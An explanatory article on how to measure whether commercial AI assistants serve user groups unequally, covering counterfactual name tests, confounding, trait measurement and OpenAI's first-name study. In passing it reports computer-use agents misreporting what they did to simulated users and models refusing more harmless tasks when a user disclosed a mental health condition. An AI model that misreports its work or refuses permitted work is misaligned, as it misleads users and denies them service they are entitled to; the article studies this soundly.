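# Fairness across user groups in comparisons of commercial AI assistants

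## What unequal service by an AI assistant means

An AI assistant is a product that answers requests made in ordinary language. The best-known commercial ones are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which people use to draft letters, ask about symptoms, learn mathematics and write programs. Comparisons usually give each assistant one average score. That average can hide unequal service, which means that an assistant works better for some user groups than for others. A user group is a set of people who share a demographic trait, such as age, ethnicity, education or first language, or a psychological one, such as personality or a way of solving problems.

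Much research on fairness in machine learning examines institutions that use software to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness toward those people third-person fairness, and fairness toward the person using the assistant first-person fairness. The two need different measurements. An auditor can compare a bank's approval rates across groups of applicants. A conversation about a cover letter contains no approval to count, so the auditor has to judge whether open-ended answers are equally good.

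*Fairlearn* (2023), which describes a software toolkit for assessing fairness, uses a similar pair of terms. Allocation harms arise when a system distributes opportunities or resources, and quality-of-service harms arise when it works less well for members of one group. The match is imperfect because one of the paper's examples of a quality-of-service harm is a vision system that makes more errors on images of women with darker skin, and the woman in the picture need not be the system's user. Users can also be harmed in ways that a score for the final answer doesn't measure. The taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) includes alienation and extra labour as well as the loss of the service itself. An example of extra labour is having to reword a question three times to get a good answer.

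### The assistant and the model behind it

Besides its language model, an assistant has hidden instructions, memory, safety filters and an interface, and any of these can change what a user gets. But researchers tend to test the model alone, through a programming interface (API), because they can send it thousands of requests automatically.

For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems identical prompts from nine benchmarks, through both the API and the chat interface. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the systems' rankings only partly matched between the two (a mean rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order). On one test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through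 the API (92.4 to 87.3) but slightly lower in the chat interface (88.3 to 89.0). Some of the differences in ranking are probably noise among systems with similar scores. The correlation was 0.11 on a benchmark where every system scored between about 92 and 96 percent, and 0.96 on one where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 percent. Version differences may also explain part of the gap, since providers do not disclose exactly which version of a model the chat interface uses.

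Wang and colleagues switched off memory and personalization to get a clean comparison, and for a study of user groups that choice matters more than the averages. Memory is one way an assistant gets information about the user, so their figures don't show how far a gap between groups in the product differs from a gap in the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chat interfaces, also points out that many product updates happen silently and that even a version with a fixed name can change. A report of results about an assistant therefore needs to include the test date and how the assistant was accessed.

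### Group gap, interaction and crossover

Suppose an evaluator scores two assistants from 0 to 100 for two user groups of equal size. The numbers are invented.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Group 1 minus group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 | 70 | 75 | 10 |
| Assistant B | 75 | 74 | 74.5 | 1 |
| A minus B | 5 | −4 | 0.5 | 9 |

A group gap is the difference in one assistant's measured quality between two user groups. Suppose assistant A scores ten points higher for group 1 than for group 2, and assistant B scores one point higher. An interaction is present when the difference between the two assistants varies by group. If A leads B by five points in group 1 and trails by four in group 2, the interaction is 5 − (−4) = 9 points. Subtracting B's group gap from A's gives the same result, 10 − 1 = 9.

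This interaction is also a crossover, because A serves group 1 better and B serves group 2 better. If B scored 75 and 65 instead, both assistants would have a gap of ten points between the groups, so the interaction would be zero and A would lead by five points in both groups. If B scored 75 and 69, A would lead by five points in group 1 and by one point in group 2. That would be an interaction without a crossover, and a buyer could still choose A without knowing which group the users belong to.

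A crossover is also more robust than a weaker interaction because it remains under any rescaling of the four scores that keeps their order. Whether a weaker interaction appears can depend on the scale. If A beats B by 80 to 40 in one group and by 40 to 20 in the other, A's lead shrinks from 40 points to 20, but A scores twice as high as B in both groups.

Neither assistant in the table is better on every measure. A's average is half a point higher, but B has the smaller gap and the better score for the worse-served group, 74 against 70. The smaller gap alone would be a poor reason to choose B, since an assistant that scored 60 for both groups would have no gap and would serve everyone worse.

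### What the scores can measure

A score of 80 can measure any of four different outcomes. Answer quality is how correct, complete or clear the response is by some standard. Task success is whether the person achieved their goal. Satisfaction is how the person rates the experience. Preference is which of two answers or assistants the person picks, usually in a pairwise comparison, where they see both and can also declare a tie.

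The gap between answer quality and task success can be very large. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain and asked them to name relevant conditions and decide what to do. When the three models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. In conversation with participants, the same models mentioned one in roughly 66 to 73 percent of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and did worse than a control group that could use a search engine or any other method. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, so the size of the loss may not hold for current assistants. But in any conversation, information can be lost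 both in what the user tells the assistant and in what the user takes from the reply, and either loss could differ between groups.

Satisfaction can also diverge from accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several sets of instructions, one of which put accuracy ahead of agreement with the user. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, that version ended with 81.9 percent of its answers correct, against 59.6 percent for the model without added instructions. But in a study with 200 people who discussed policy topics, its mean satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41. In another study, with 198 people who revised emails using the model's feedback, the final quality of the writing did not detectably differ. The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, and the instructions changed the model's tone as well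 as its readiness to agree, so these results don't show that people like wrong answers. They are still a good reason not to treat a satisfaction score as a measure of accuracy.

The ranking of current models can also depend on which outcome is measured. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 806 tasks, from tutoring to travel planning, with language models playing users who had different needs. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on task performance and fifth on meeting the needs that users expressed. GPT-6 Sol came fifteenth on task performance and second on meeting needs. Among the coding conversations that produced a working program, 43.8 percent left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. An LLM judge, a language model that rates other models' answers, scored these needs, so the scores are a stand-in for satisfaction reported by people. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026),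 which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, some users disliked the outcome of completed tasks. Others thought failed tasks had been completed, in some cases because the agent had misreported what it did. Results from simulated users call for some caution, because when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, scores went up and only weakly tracked those of real people.

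Unlike the other outcomes, preference is only relative: a person may like both assistants, or dislike both, and still prefer one. Pairwise comparisons therefore supply only the bottom row of the table above, the lead of A over B within each group. They can reveal an interaction or a crossover, but not a group gap, because they do not measure how well either group fares in absolute terms. Groups may also differ in how readily they choose. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), ties made up 9.7 percent of judgements among people aged 18 to 34 and 12.5 percent among those aged 55 and over.

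### Three sources of a group gap

Assistant A's ten-point gap could arise in three ways, and each calls for a different response from its maker. The assistant may answer the same request differently depending on who seems to be asking (treatment). One group may write differently or ask for different things, and get worse answers as a result (performance). Or the groups may receive equally good answers and judge them differently (evaluation).

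A counterfactual test isolates differences in treatment by sending the same request several times and changing only the sign of who is asking, such as a name in the assistant's memory. Assistants vary their answers from one run to the next even for the same user, so Eloundou and colleagues, who replayed real ChatGPT requests under different names, compared distributions of answers rather than single pairs. The result also depends on which features of the answers the tester compares. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), two models gave users of different stated identities equal access, as judged by refusals, but automatic measures of sentiment, politeness and hedging showed systematic differences. Deciding whether a more hedged answer is worse requires a further judgement.

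A counterfactual test cannot detect the performance source because it gives every group the same words, whereas real groups word their requests differently. Bassignana and Cercas Curry (2025), in *The AI Gap*, surveyed 1,000 people and collected 6,482 prompts from their past use of language models. Tasks, topics and phrasing all differed with socioeconomic status; people of lower status, for example, used more concrete language and more often wrote "hello" and "thank you". These findings show that groups ask differently, but not whether some get worse answers. To test that, an evaluator needs requests from each group for the same task, without signs of identity, and judges who score the answers by one standard without knowing whose request each one answers.

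Some evidence suggests that the way people ask can matter this much. In the health tasks of Deng and colleagues, one simulated patient volunteered information and another was a private, hurried novice. Given the same clinical case, all 20 models covered more of what a consultation should cover when they talked to the forthcoming patient, scoring about seven points out of 100 higher on average. The two patients differ in several traits at once, so the comparison does not show which trait caused the difference.

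Treatment and performance are hard to separate when a user's wording also signals their group, as dialect does. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by putting questions to it in different dialects through the mobile app and scoring the answers for unsureness and incorrectness. A worse answer could mean that the assistant failed to understand the sentence or that it responded to the kind of person the dialect suggested. The effect on the user is the same in both cases, but the developer would have to fix a different problem in each.

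An evaluator can find the evaluation source by showing identical answers to members of both groups. People do judge such answers by different standards. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people judge harm from AI, more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, and raters with more exposure to online toxicity gave higher ones. Questionnaires have the same problem, because a 4 out of 5 may reflect more enthusiasm in one group than in another. The standard check is a test of measurement invariance, which examines in turn whether the items form the same pattern in each group, whether each item tracks the underlying trait equally strongly, and whether people at the same level of the trait give the same average answers. Group averages are comparable only if the scale passes the last step. The questionnaire in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic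 Writing* (2026) passed all three steps across gender, field of study and whether students were the first in their family at university. Its fit index changed by at most 0.002 between steps, within the tolerance of 0.01. That questionnaire measures reliance, so a satisfaction scale would need its own test.

A single experiment could in principle separate all three sources. The evaluator would take requests that each group wrote for the same task, send every request with each group's sign, and have members of both groups rate every answer, making eight combinations. Suppose answers to group 1's requests, sent with group 1's sign and rated by group 1, average 80. Changing only the sign lowers the average to 78, switching to group 2's requests lowers it to 72, and switching to group 2's raters lowers it to 70. Treatment then accounts for two points of A's gap, performance for six and evaluation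 for two. The split may depend on the order of the changes (the assistant might react to the sign only when a request is vague), and running all eight combinations would reveal that. The design works for single answers but not for longer conversations, where the first reply affects what the user writes next, so the evaluator can't replay a whole chat under another name.

Evaluators who have only usage logs must estimate users' satisfaction from their behaviour. Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues did this for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017), using 32 million views of results pages. Older users looked better served on all four behavioural measures, which included how seldom people reworded a query and how many results they stayed on for more than 30 seconds. The researchers then kept only searches meant to reach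 a specific website in which users of every age group had typed the same query, seen the same results and settled on the same link. Most of the age difference disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from what people searched for. A slight advantage for older users persisted in the other analyses and also appeared at a competing search engine. The researchers suspected that it reflected other differences between age groups more than real satisfaction. A slow reader, for instance, may spend more than 30 seconds on a page that isn't useful.

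However, matching can hide unequal service because it discards most rare queries, which 39 percent of younger users made, against 30 percent of older users. If Bing handled those queries badly, it served younger people worse in practice, and the matched comparison could not have shown it.

### Different treatment on purpose

A treatment gap is not always a defect, and deciding whether one is unfair requires criteria beyond the measurement itself. Eloundou and colleagues give reasons both for ignoring and for using what a user's name suggests. An assistant might ignore it because names don't reliably indicate demographic traits, or might adapt to the likely user where that raises the expected benefit. In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of the same research, OpenAI wrote that it wants ChatGPT to tailor answers to users' preferences without introducing harmful bias.

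Age is the clearest case of deliberate difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes stricter rules for users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18. The rules cover sexual content, eating disorders and body image, age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, emotional reliance, self-harm and graphic violence. With these users, the model should not engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI trained some of these limits into the model. It built others around the model, such as filters on sensitive content, break reminders and parental controls, which a test of the model alone would miss.

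A counterfactual test that changed only the user's age from 30 to 16 should find a treatment gap in these areas, which would be a sign that the safeguard works. The same test might find that the 16-year-old also gets a poorer explanation of algebra, which none of the listed rules requires. An evaluator can tell the two gaps apart only by reporting results by topic. Because the system predicts age, an adult it mistakes for a teenager gets the teenager's service. If such mistakes are more common for some groups of adults than for others, a rule about age will produce an unintended gap between those groups.

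## Choosing and measuring the user groups

A comparison of assistants can cover only a few of the ways users differ, so the evaluator has to decide early which groups to include. Some traits belong in the study because they are legally or socially important. Discrimination law in many countries covers sex, ethnicity, age and disability, and a gap between groups defined by one of these traits matters even if nobody can explain it. Other traits belong because they could plausibly affect the quality of the answers. For instance, people writing in a second language may word requests less precisely, whereas there is no obvious reason why left-handed users would get worse answers.

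Earlier evidence can help an evaluator decide whether to include a user group. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) analysed which features of answers people favour and found that experts and non-experts had nearly the same preferences. Both preferred longer answers with more structured formatting, the non-experts slightly more strongly. An evaluator who studies preferences on a small budget might therefore choose not to group users by expertise, although experts and non-experts could still differ in how many factual errors they notice.

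Size matters because a group that makes up half a percent of the population will supply about five people in a random sample of 1,000. An evaluator with a strong reason to study such a group should recruit its members separately.

The evaluator should also write the list down before seeing any results. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial of a chatbot for people in distress after a break-up. The researchers named six user characteristics in advance, such as attachment anxiety and time since the break-up, and none of them significantly changed the chatbot's effect. Analyses they added afterwards suggested larger effects for men and for younger people. Those results are only weak evidence that gender or age matters, but they are a good reason to name both in advance next time.

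### Self-reported, panel-supplied and inferred traits

The simplest way to learn someone's group is to ask, and for ethnicity or first language their own answer is usually the best source. Psychological states are harder to measure this way because they change. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 766 people who had also completed an eight-question scale of depressive symptoms. The scale covers the previous two weeks, but many of the histories went back months, so someone with a high score may have been well during most of their conversations.

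Recruitment companies such as Prolific keep their members' answers to earlier questions, which evaluators can use to invite people by group. But the answers may be out of date, and members who earn money from each study have a motive to claim traits that qualify them. Asking one or two of the questions again during the study will expose some of the wrong answers.

An evaluator who has only usage logs may try to infer the trait from the text. Sehgal and colleagues tested this by predicting who scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms. Their best model ranked a random person from the higher-scoring group above a random person from the other group 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It flagged 49 percent of the 195 people in the higher-scoring group, but only 34 percent of the people it flagged were in that group.

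Errors of this size would hide almost any gap. The same figures imply that about 21 percent of the people the model did not flag also belonged to the higher-scoring group. If an assistant's scores for the two real groups were ten points apart, and the model's errors were unrelated to answer quality, a comparison of flagged and unflagged users would show a gap of only about 1.4 points. In practice the errors probably are related to answer quality, since the model relies on wording, which also affects the answers.

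Inference also intrudes most on privacy, because it means guessing at health information the person never gave. According to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), people turn to assistants for support partly because of the stigma of seeking care. They may therefore object strongly to such a guess. Participants who self-report know what they are disclosing and can decline. Panel data falls in between, since members gave the answers themselves, but perhaps not with this study in mind.

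Inferred traits are the right ones to use only when the assistant itself acts on the inference. For example, to find out how ChatGPT's rules for teenagers affect adults, an evaluator needs both a user's real age and the age the system predicted.

### Personality as a scale and as a type

Psychologists usually describe personality with five continuous scales, called the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood) and openness to experience. In *Personality cannot be predicted from the power of resting state EEG* (2014), 309 people answered a 240-item questionnaire, and their scores on each scale formed roughly a bell curve. Most people were near the middle, with no natural gap where they could be divided into groups.

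The Keirsey Temperament Sorter instead assigns each person one of four types, which condense those of the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. Rationals are analytical, Idealists imaginative and guided by values, Guardians responsible and organised, and Artisans adaptable and quick to act. In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the sorter to compare GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 among 32 students, eight of each type, and reported that two of the types had opposite preferences. They chose it over the Big Five because balancing groups on five scales would have required many more people, but they acknowledged that personality is a spectrum.

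Replacing scores with categories also increases the sample size a study needs. When an evaluator splits a normally distributed scale at its median, the resulting high-low variable has a correlation of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with the original scores. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) calculates that this split loses about 36 percent of the variance that the scale could explain, so a study needs about 157 people to match the statistical power of 100 people with the original scores. Uneven splits lose more. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021) found a weaker relationship after a split at the lowest quarter than after one at the median. Using three or more categories loses less information, as *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) points out.

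Dividing a scale into groups can also hide the point at which the better assistant changes. Suppose assistant A leads B by two points among people of average extraversion, and the lead drops by four points for every standard deviation above the average. The lead reaches zero half a standard deviation above the average, so B is the better choice for the 31 percent of people beyond that point. An evaluator who split the scale at the median would see B ahead by an average of 1.2 points in the more extraverted half and might recommend it to everyone in that half, even though 38 percent of them would do better with A.

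Yunusov and colleagues' argument about sample size therefore applies only if the evaluator needs groups. A regression can use every participant to estimate how A's lead changes with each score. Even the Keirsey model produces a score for each temperament, according to *Functional Clustering of Discount Functions for Behavioral Investor Profiling* (2024), and an evaluator who has those scores can use them directly. Groups are still useful for presenting results, or when a threshold is itself meaningful, as in the depression scale.

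### Five problem-solving styles

*Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses traits designed to explain how people use software, which personality scales were not. Its 36-question survey measures five problem-solving styles: attitude toward risk when using technology, confidence with computers, motivation (using technology as a tool or for fun), information processing (gathering everything first or acting on selected pieces) and learning (following a process or tinkering).

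The study used data from 16 experiments with 1,016 people in total. Each experiment tested one guideline for designing AI products, such as explaining why the system did what it did. Participants read short descriptions of two imaginary office products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it, and rated each on ten statements such as "I would feel in control while using the product." The researchers split the participants in each experiment at the median score for each style, which left about 30 people in each group.

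Anderson and colleagues counted 112 disparities between the two halves, 33 of them for attitude toward risk and 28 for confidence. In 95 of the 112, the lower ratings came from the people who were more averse to risk, less confident, more task-oriented, more thorough or more reliant on a set process. Women were more likely than men to have at least three of these five styles (51 percent versus 34 percent). They concluded that styles could help explain demographic differences in how people experience AI products, and could show designers what to change. The finding that cautious users want to see an explanation before they trust a feature is more useful to a designer than the finding that women feel less in control.

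The count of 112 disparities overstates the evidence because the researchers made it before correcting for the number of tests. Sixteen experiments, five styles, ten ratings and two products allow 1,600 comparisons. About 80 of these would look significant by chance if the researchers had tested them all, though they skipped the smallest differences. In the experiment with the most striking results for risk, 16 of 20 comparisons were significant before the correction and 10 after it. Chance alone would not explain why so many disparities are in the same direction, but a general habit of giving lower ratings might. Because nobody used a real product, the study cannot show whether the lower ratings reflect that habit or worse service.

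The evidence that styles explain demographic differences in ratings is also incomplete. A study would have to find a gender gap in the ratings and show that it shrinks between women and men with the same styles. Anderson and colleagues showed only that styles are associated with ratings and that gender is associated with styles.

### Neurodivergent, lonely and distressed users

Recent work on psychological groups has focused on users whom an assistant could harm by misjudging them. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) examines 345,000 answers that six models gave to everyday dilemmas, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining a social invitation in 74.4 percent of cases with the statement and 15.5 percent without it. All six models advised declining more often with the statement, but the size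 of the increase varied. Averaged over all the dilemmas, the relative change in advice was 0.25 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models are old, and a larger change isn't necessarily worse. The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic adults, some of whom found the cautious advice affirming and others infantilizing.

In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) gave a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 profiles of users with autism, ADHD or dyslexia. The profiles alone made the models use more headings and hedge less, but hardly changed how much they encouraged users to hide their traits to seem "normal". Explicit instructions against such advice reduced it by 36 to 44 percent. The profiles also listed preferences for format and tone, so these preferences, rather than the diagnosis, may have caused the changes in style. LLMs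 scored the answers, and no neurodivergent person rated them.

AI assistants may refuse requests from users with mental health conditions more often than requests from other users. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models harmless multi-step tasks, with a short biography of the user in some versions. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 percent of the tasks with no biography, 38.1 percent with an ordinary one and 46.0 percent when the biography ended with "I have a mental health condition." Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.4, 13.1 and 15.9 percent. The ordinary biography is the fair baseline, so the disclosure added about eight percentage points for Opus 4.5 and three for Sonnet 4.5. Effects of this kind were modest, and not all of them remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

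Studies of real users have found less. In Sehgal and colleagues' histories, people with more depressive symptoms sought support in 11.3 percent of the conversations examined, compared with 5.3 percent for the others. Yet in conversations about health, ChatGPT referred the two groups to professionals at nearly the same rate (16.9 and 16.0 percent). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end, so comparisons between lonely users and others have to adjust for initial loneliness. After that adjustment, people who tended to form strong attachments still ended up lonelier. This analysis was exploratory, and the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the difference may be unrelated to ChatGPT.

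Two other studies compare assistants instead of users. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) found that Claude explicitly acknowledged the risk in all its answers to high-risk messages and Gemini in 83 percent, while ChatGPT, Grok and Llama did so in fewer than half. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which used newer models and a broader set of mental health conversations, found no clear difference in quality between the leading models, although their refusal rates differed. Neither study includes a comparison group of users who are not distressed, so neither can show whether the differences between assistants depend on user distress.

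### When one trait stands in for another

Groups differ in more than the trait that defines them. Suppose an assistant scores 80 for experienced users and 60 for beginners, whatever their age. If 80 percent of younger users and 40 percent of older users are experienced, the averages will be 76 and 68. The evaluator would report an age gap of eight points even though age itself has no effect on the scores. This is confounding, and it can also occur when groups differ in task or first language.

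Differences in task are a particular problem when comparing psychological groups. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that people with less social support are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, so comparing lonely users with others partly means comparing companionship with tasks such as homework and email. Different conditions also call for different responses. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 79.3 percent of answers for adult ADHD recommended a professional, compared with 95.5 percent for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and this difference may be appropriate.

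Evaluators usually record the likely confounders, then either compare people who match on them or adjust for them in a regression. ChatGPT had seemed to agree more uncritically with users who had more symptoms, but this association was no longer reliable after Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for topic, model version, date and other factors. Adjusting for topic, like matching in the Bing study, can hide unequal service. It would do so here if depressed users more often raise topics on which the assistant is too agreeable. Evaluators should therefore report the unadjusted figure, which describes what a group experiences, along with the adjusted figure, which gives a clue to the cause.

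Assigning people to assistants at random makes the comparison between A and B fair within each group, so a crossover between younger and older users would be real. But the crossover would not show that age was the reason, because nobody can assign age at random.

### The cost of combining traits

An evaluator could try to separate the traits by recruiting people with every combination of them. Three age bands, two genders, four ethnicities and three levels of education make 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations. With 50 people in each, the study needs 3,600 people per assistant if each person tests only one. Adding a yes-or-no question about first language doubles that to 7,200.

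Even then, comparisons between individual cells are imprecise. If scores within a cell have a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimated interaction between two cells and two assistants has a 95 percent margin of error of about 11 points, which is more than the nine-point interaction in the invented table earlier. With the same 3,600 people per assistant, the margin of error for an interaction with gender alone would be about two points, because each gender would contain 1,800 people.

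A plan that needs fewer people is to analyse each trait separately, adjust for the others and add only the combinations there is a reason to test. Age and gender could be one such combination, since Anderson and colleagues found that risk aversion rose with age among men and fell with age among women. Crossing those two traits would give six cells of 600 people each, and the margin for an interaction between two of the cells would be about three points.

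## Testing whether stated identity changes the answer

Once the groups are chosen, an evaluator can begin with a counterfactual test, which changes only the user's stated identity and needs no participants. The test detects only differences in treatment, but it gives unusually clear evidence of cause, because any systematic difference in the answers must come from the change in identity.

### Running a counterfactual test

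The evaluator first chooses a fixed set of requests, preferably sampled from what people really ask. The evaluator must then remove requests that reveal who wrote them, because a CV with "Michael" at the top would contradict a profile that calls the user Emily. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, Eloundou and colleagues removed such requests and found they made up a tiny share of the total.

Then the evaluator adds a cue to the user's identity, such as a first name or a short biography, to the assistant's memory, the user's custom instructions or the conversation itself. A name may also suggest an age or a social class, so each group needs many names. With only one name per group, the evaluator could mistake an effect of the name "Ashley" for an effect of gender. To compare women and men, Eloundou and colleagues used 15 names for each, all very common in US birth records from 1960 to 2023. To compare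 Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users, they used 40 names for each combination of race and gender.

Comparing two identities shows whether the answers differ, but not which group's answers are unusual. The evaluator needs a control without the identity to find that out. A neutral profile is a better control than an empty one because any personal information may change the answers, as an ordinary biography did in Yildirim's tests of refusals. Eloundou and colleagues used a neutral profile in an extension of their study, comparing "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." with "I live in Canada."

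An evaluator needs several answers to each request for each identity, because assistants answer differently from one run to the next. One request in the OpenAI study was "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the user's name was Ashley, 48 percent of ChatGPT's answers were about early childhood education, compared with 5 percent when it was Anthony. Even with a difference this large, an evaluator who collected one answer for each name would have a 52 percent chance of getting the same subject twice (0.48 × 0.05 + 0.52 × 0.95).

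Graders should not see which group each answer was for. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o as an LLM judge. When they told it which answer went to which group, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They therefore hid the groups and replaced the user's name in the answers with a placeholder. They also showed each pair of answers in both orders, because the judge tended to favour one position.

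They also analysed refusals separately. An assistant may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, and the judge tended to flag such a pair as biased even when both groups were refused equally often. This noise can hide a rare effect. Suppose the judge flags 0.11 percent of pairs as fitting a stereotype and 0.01 percent as reversing it. The evaluator needs about 18,000 pairs to measure the difference of 0.1 percentage points to within 0.05 points. If the assistant also refuses 1 percent of requests at random, and the judge flags every pair with only one refusal, the evaluator needs about 320,000 pairs.

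Since every identity gets the same requests, the analysis should compare the answers request by request. Suppose a model answers 1,000 exam questions under two identities, getting 30 right only under the first and 10 right only under the second. Its accuracy differs by two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give a margin of about 1.9 points (at an accuracy near 95 percent), which the difference only just exceeds.

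### OpenAI's study of first names

At the time of the OpenAI study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats. Eloundou and colleagues took the first message of each chat and generated new answers under different names. They tested six models: GPT-4o and o1-preview, the smaller GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. To find out where bias arises, they had GPT-4o match about a million real requests against a list of 66 tasks in nine domains, such as writing a cover letter (employment) and debugging code (technology). About a third of the requests fitted one of the tasks.

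The test of answer quality covered only GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random English requests, including those outside the 66 tasks, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. The ratings for women's and men's names differed by less than 0.1 percent on every criterion, and the ratings for the four races differed by at most 0.15 percent. None of the differences was statistically significant.

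This is good evidence that a first name made little difference to average quality, but weaker evidence that answers were no worse for any type of request. The averages were between 4 and 5, which left little room at the top of the scale for better answers to stand out. Averaging over random requests can also hide a problem that affects only a few of them. If answers for one group were a full point worse in one chat out of 300, the group's average would fall by about 0.003 points, or less than 0.1 percent. GPT-4o would also miss any factual error that it shares with the smaller model.

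The answers differed slightly in style. The researchers had GPT-4o propose differences after reading small batches of answers, check each one across 100,000 requests, and keep those that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Answers for women's names used more general, layman-friendly language in 53 percent of comparisons (50 percent would mean no difference), and answers for men's names used more technical terms by the same margin. Stories written for women more often had a female main character. However, human raters agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about features such as simple language, so these percentages are less certain than the large sample suggests.

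### A net score for harmful stereotypes

For the main measure of bias, the judge looked at a pair of answers and decided whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. An assistant that ignores names will still produce such pairs by chance. If half of all "ece" answers were about early childhood education whatever the user's name, a quarter of the pairs would give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter would do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

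net score = rate of harmful-stereotype pairs − rate of reverse pairs

They calculated this for each request and averaged the results. A score of 0 means the two rates are equal, as they would be if names had no effect, and 1 means every pair fits the stereotype. A negative score means the answers go against the stereotype more often than they fit it.

In the "ece" example, 48 percent of Ashley's answers and 5 percent of Anthony's are about early childhood education. If the judge rates every mixed pair as harmful in one direction or the other, the score is 0.48 × 0.95 − 0.52 × 0.05 = 0.456 − 0.026 = 0.43. This equals the difference between the two shares, because p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q for any shares p and q. If the judge rated only half of the mixed pairs in each direction as harmful, the score would be half as large.

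Scores for ordinary use were far lower. GPT-4o mini averaged a fraction of 1 percent in each of the nine domains. Open-ended writing produced the highest scores, especially requests for a story, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest of the six models. Across the 66 tasks, GPT-4o mini's reverse rate was about a tenth of its harmful-stereotype rate, so the harmful pairs, though rare, were not random. Users could hardly have noticed this, because a user named Ashley doesn't see the projects that a user named Anthony gets.

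Post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, greatly reduced measured bias. The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on 19 tasks chosen partly because they had shown bias. The finished models' bias scores were about 0.21 times as high as those of the earlier versions (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.24), ranging from 0.08 times for GPT-4o mini to 0.37 times for GPT-4 Turbo.

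In one example, the request was "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini's answer for Melissa was about the ratio of adults to infants, and its answer for Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model gave both users the result of dividing 44 by 4. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better understanding of requests, since a model that recognises a division problem has less reason to draw on stereotypes. OpenAI may also have made other changes at this stage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

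### How far to trust the judge

The scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, so Eloundou and colleagues compared it with people's. They selected about 50 pairs of answers for each of four comparisons, one of gender and three of race, and asked 40 crowd workers, half from each of the two groups being compared, to rate each pair. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the workers' average, and how often the two agreed in direction.

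| Comparison | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

With only fifty pairs, the correlation of 0.86 is compatible with true values from about 0.77 to 0.92, and the correlation of 0.34 with values from about 0.07 to 0.56. Even so, the judge is clearly usable for gender and unreliable for comparing Hispanic and White users. The racial scores were lower than the gender scores, but because the judge's reliability varies so much, that does not show that race affected the assistant's answers less.

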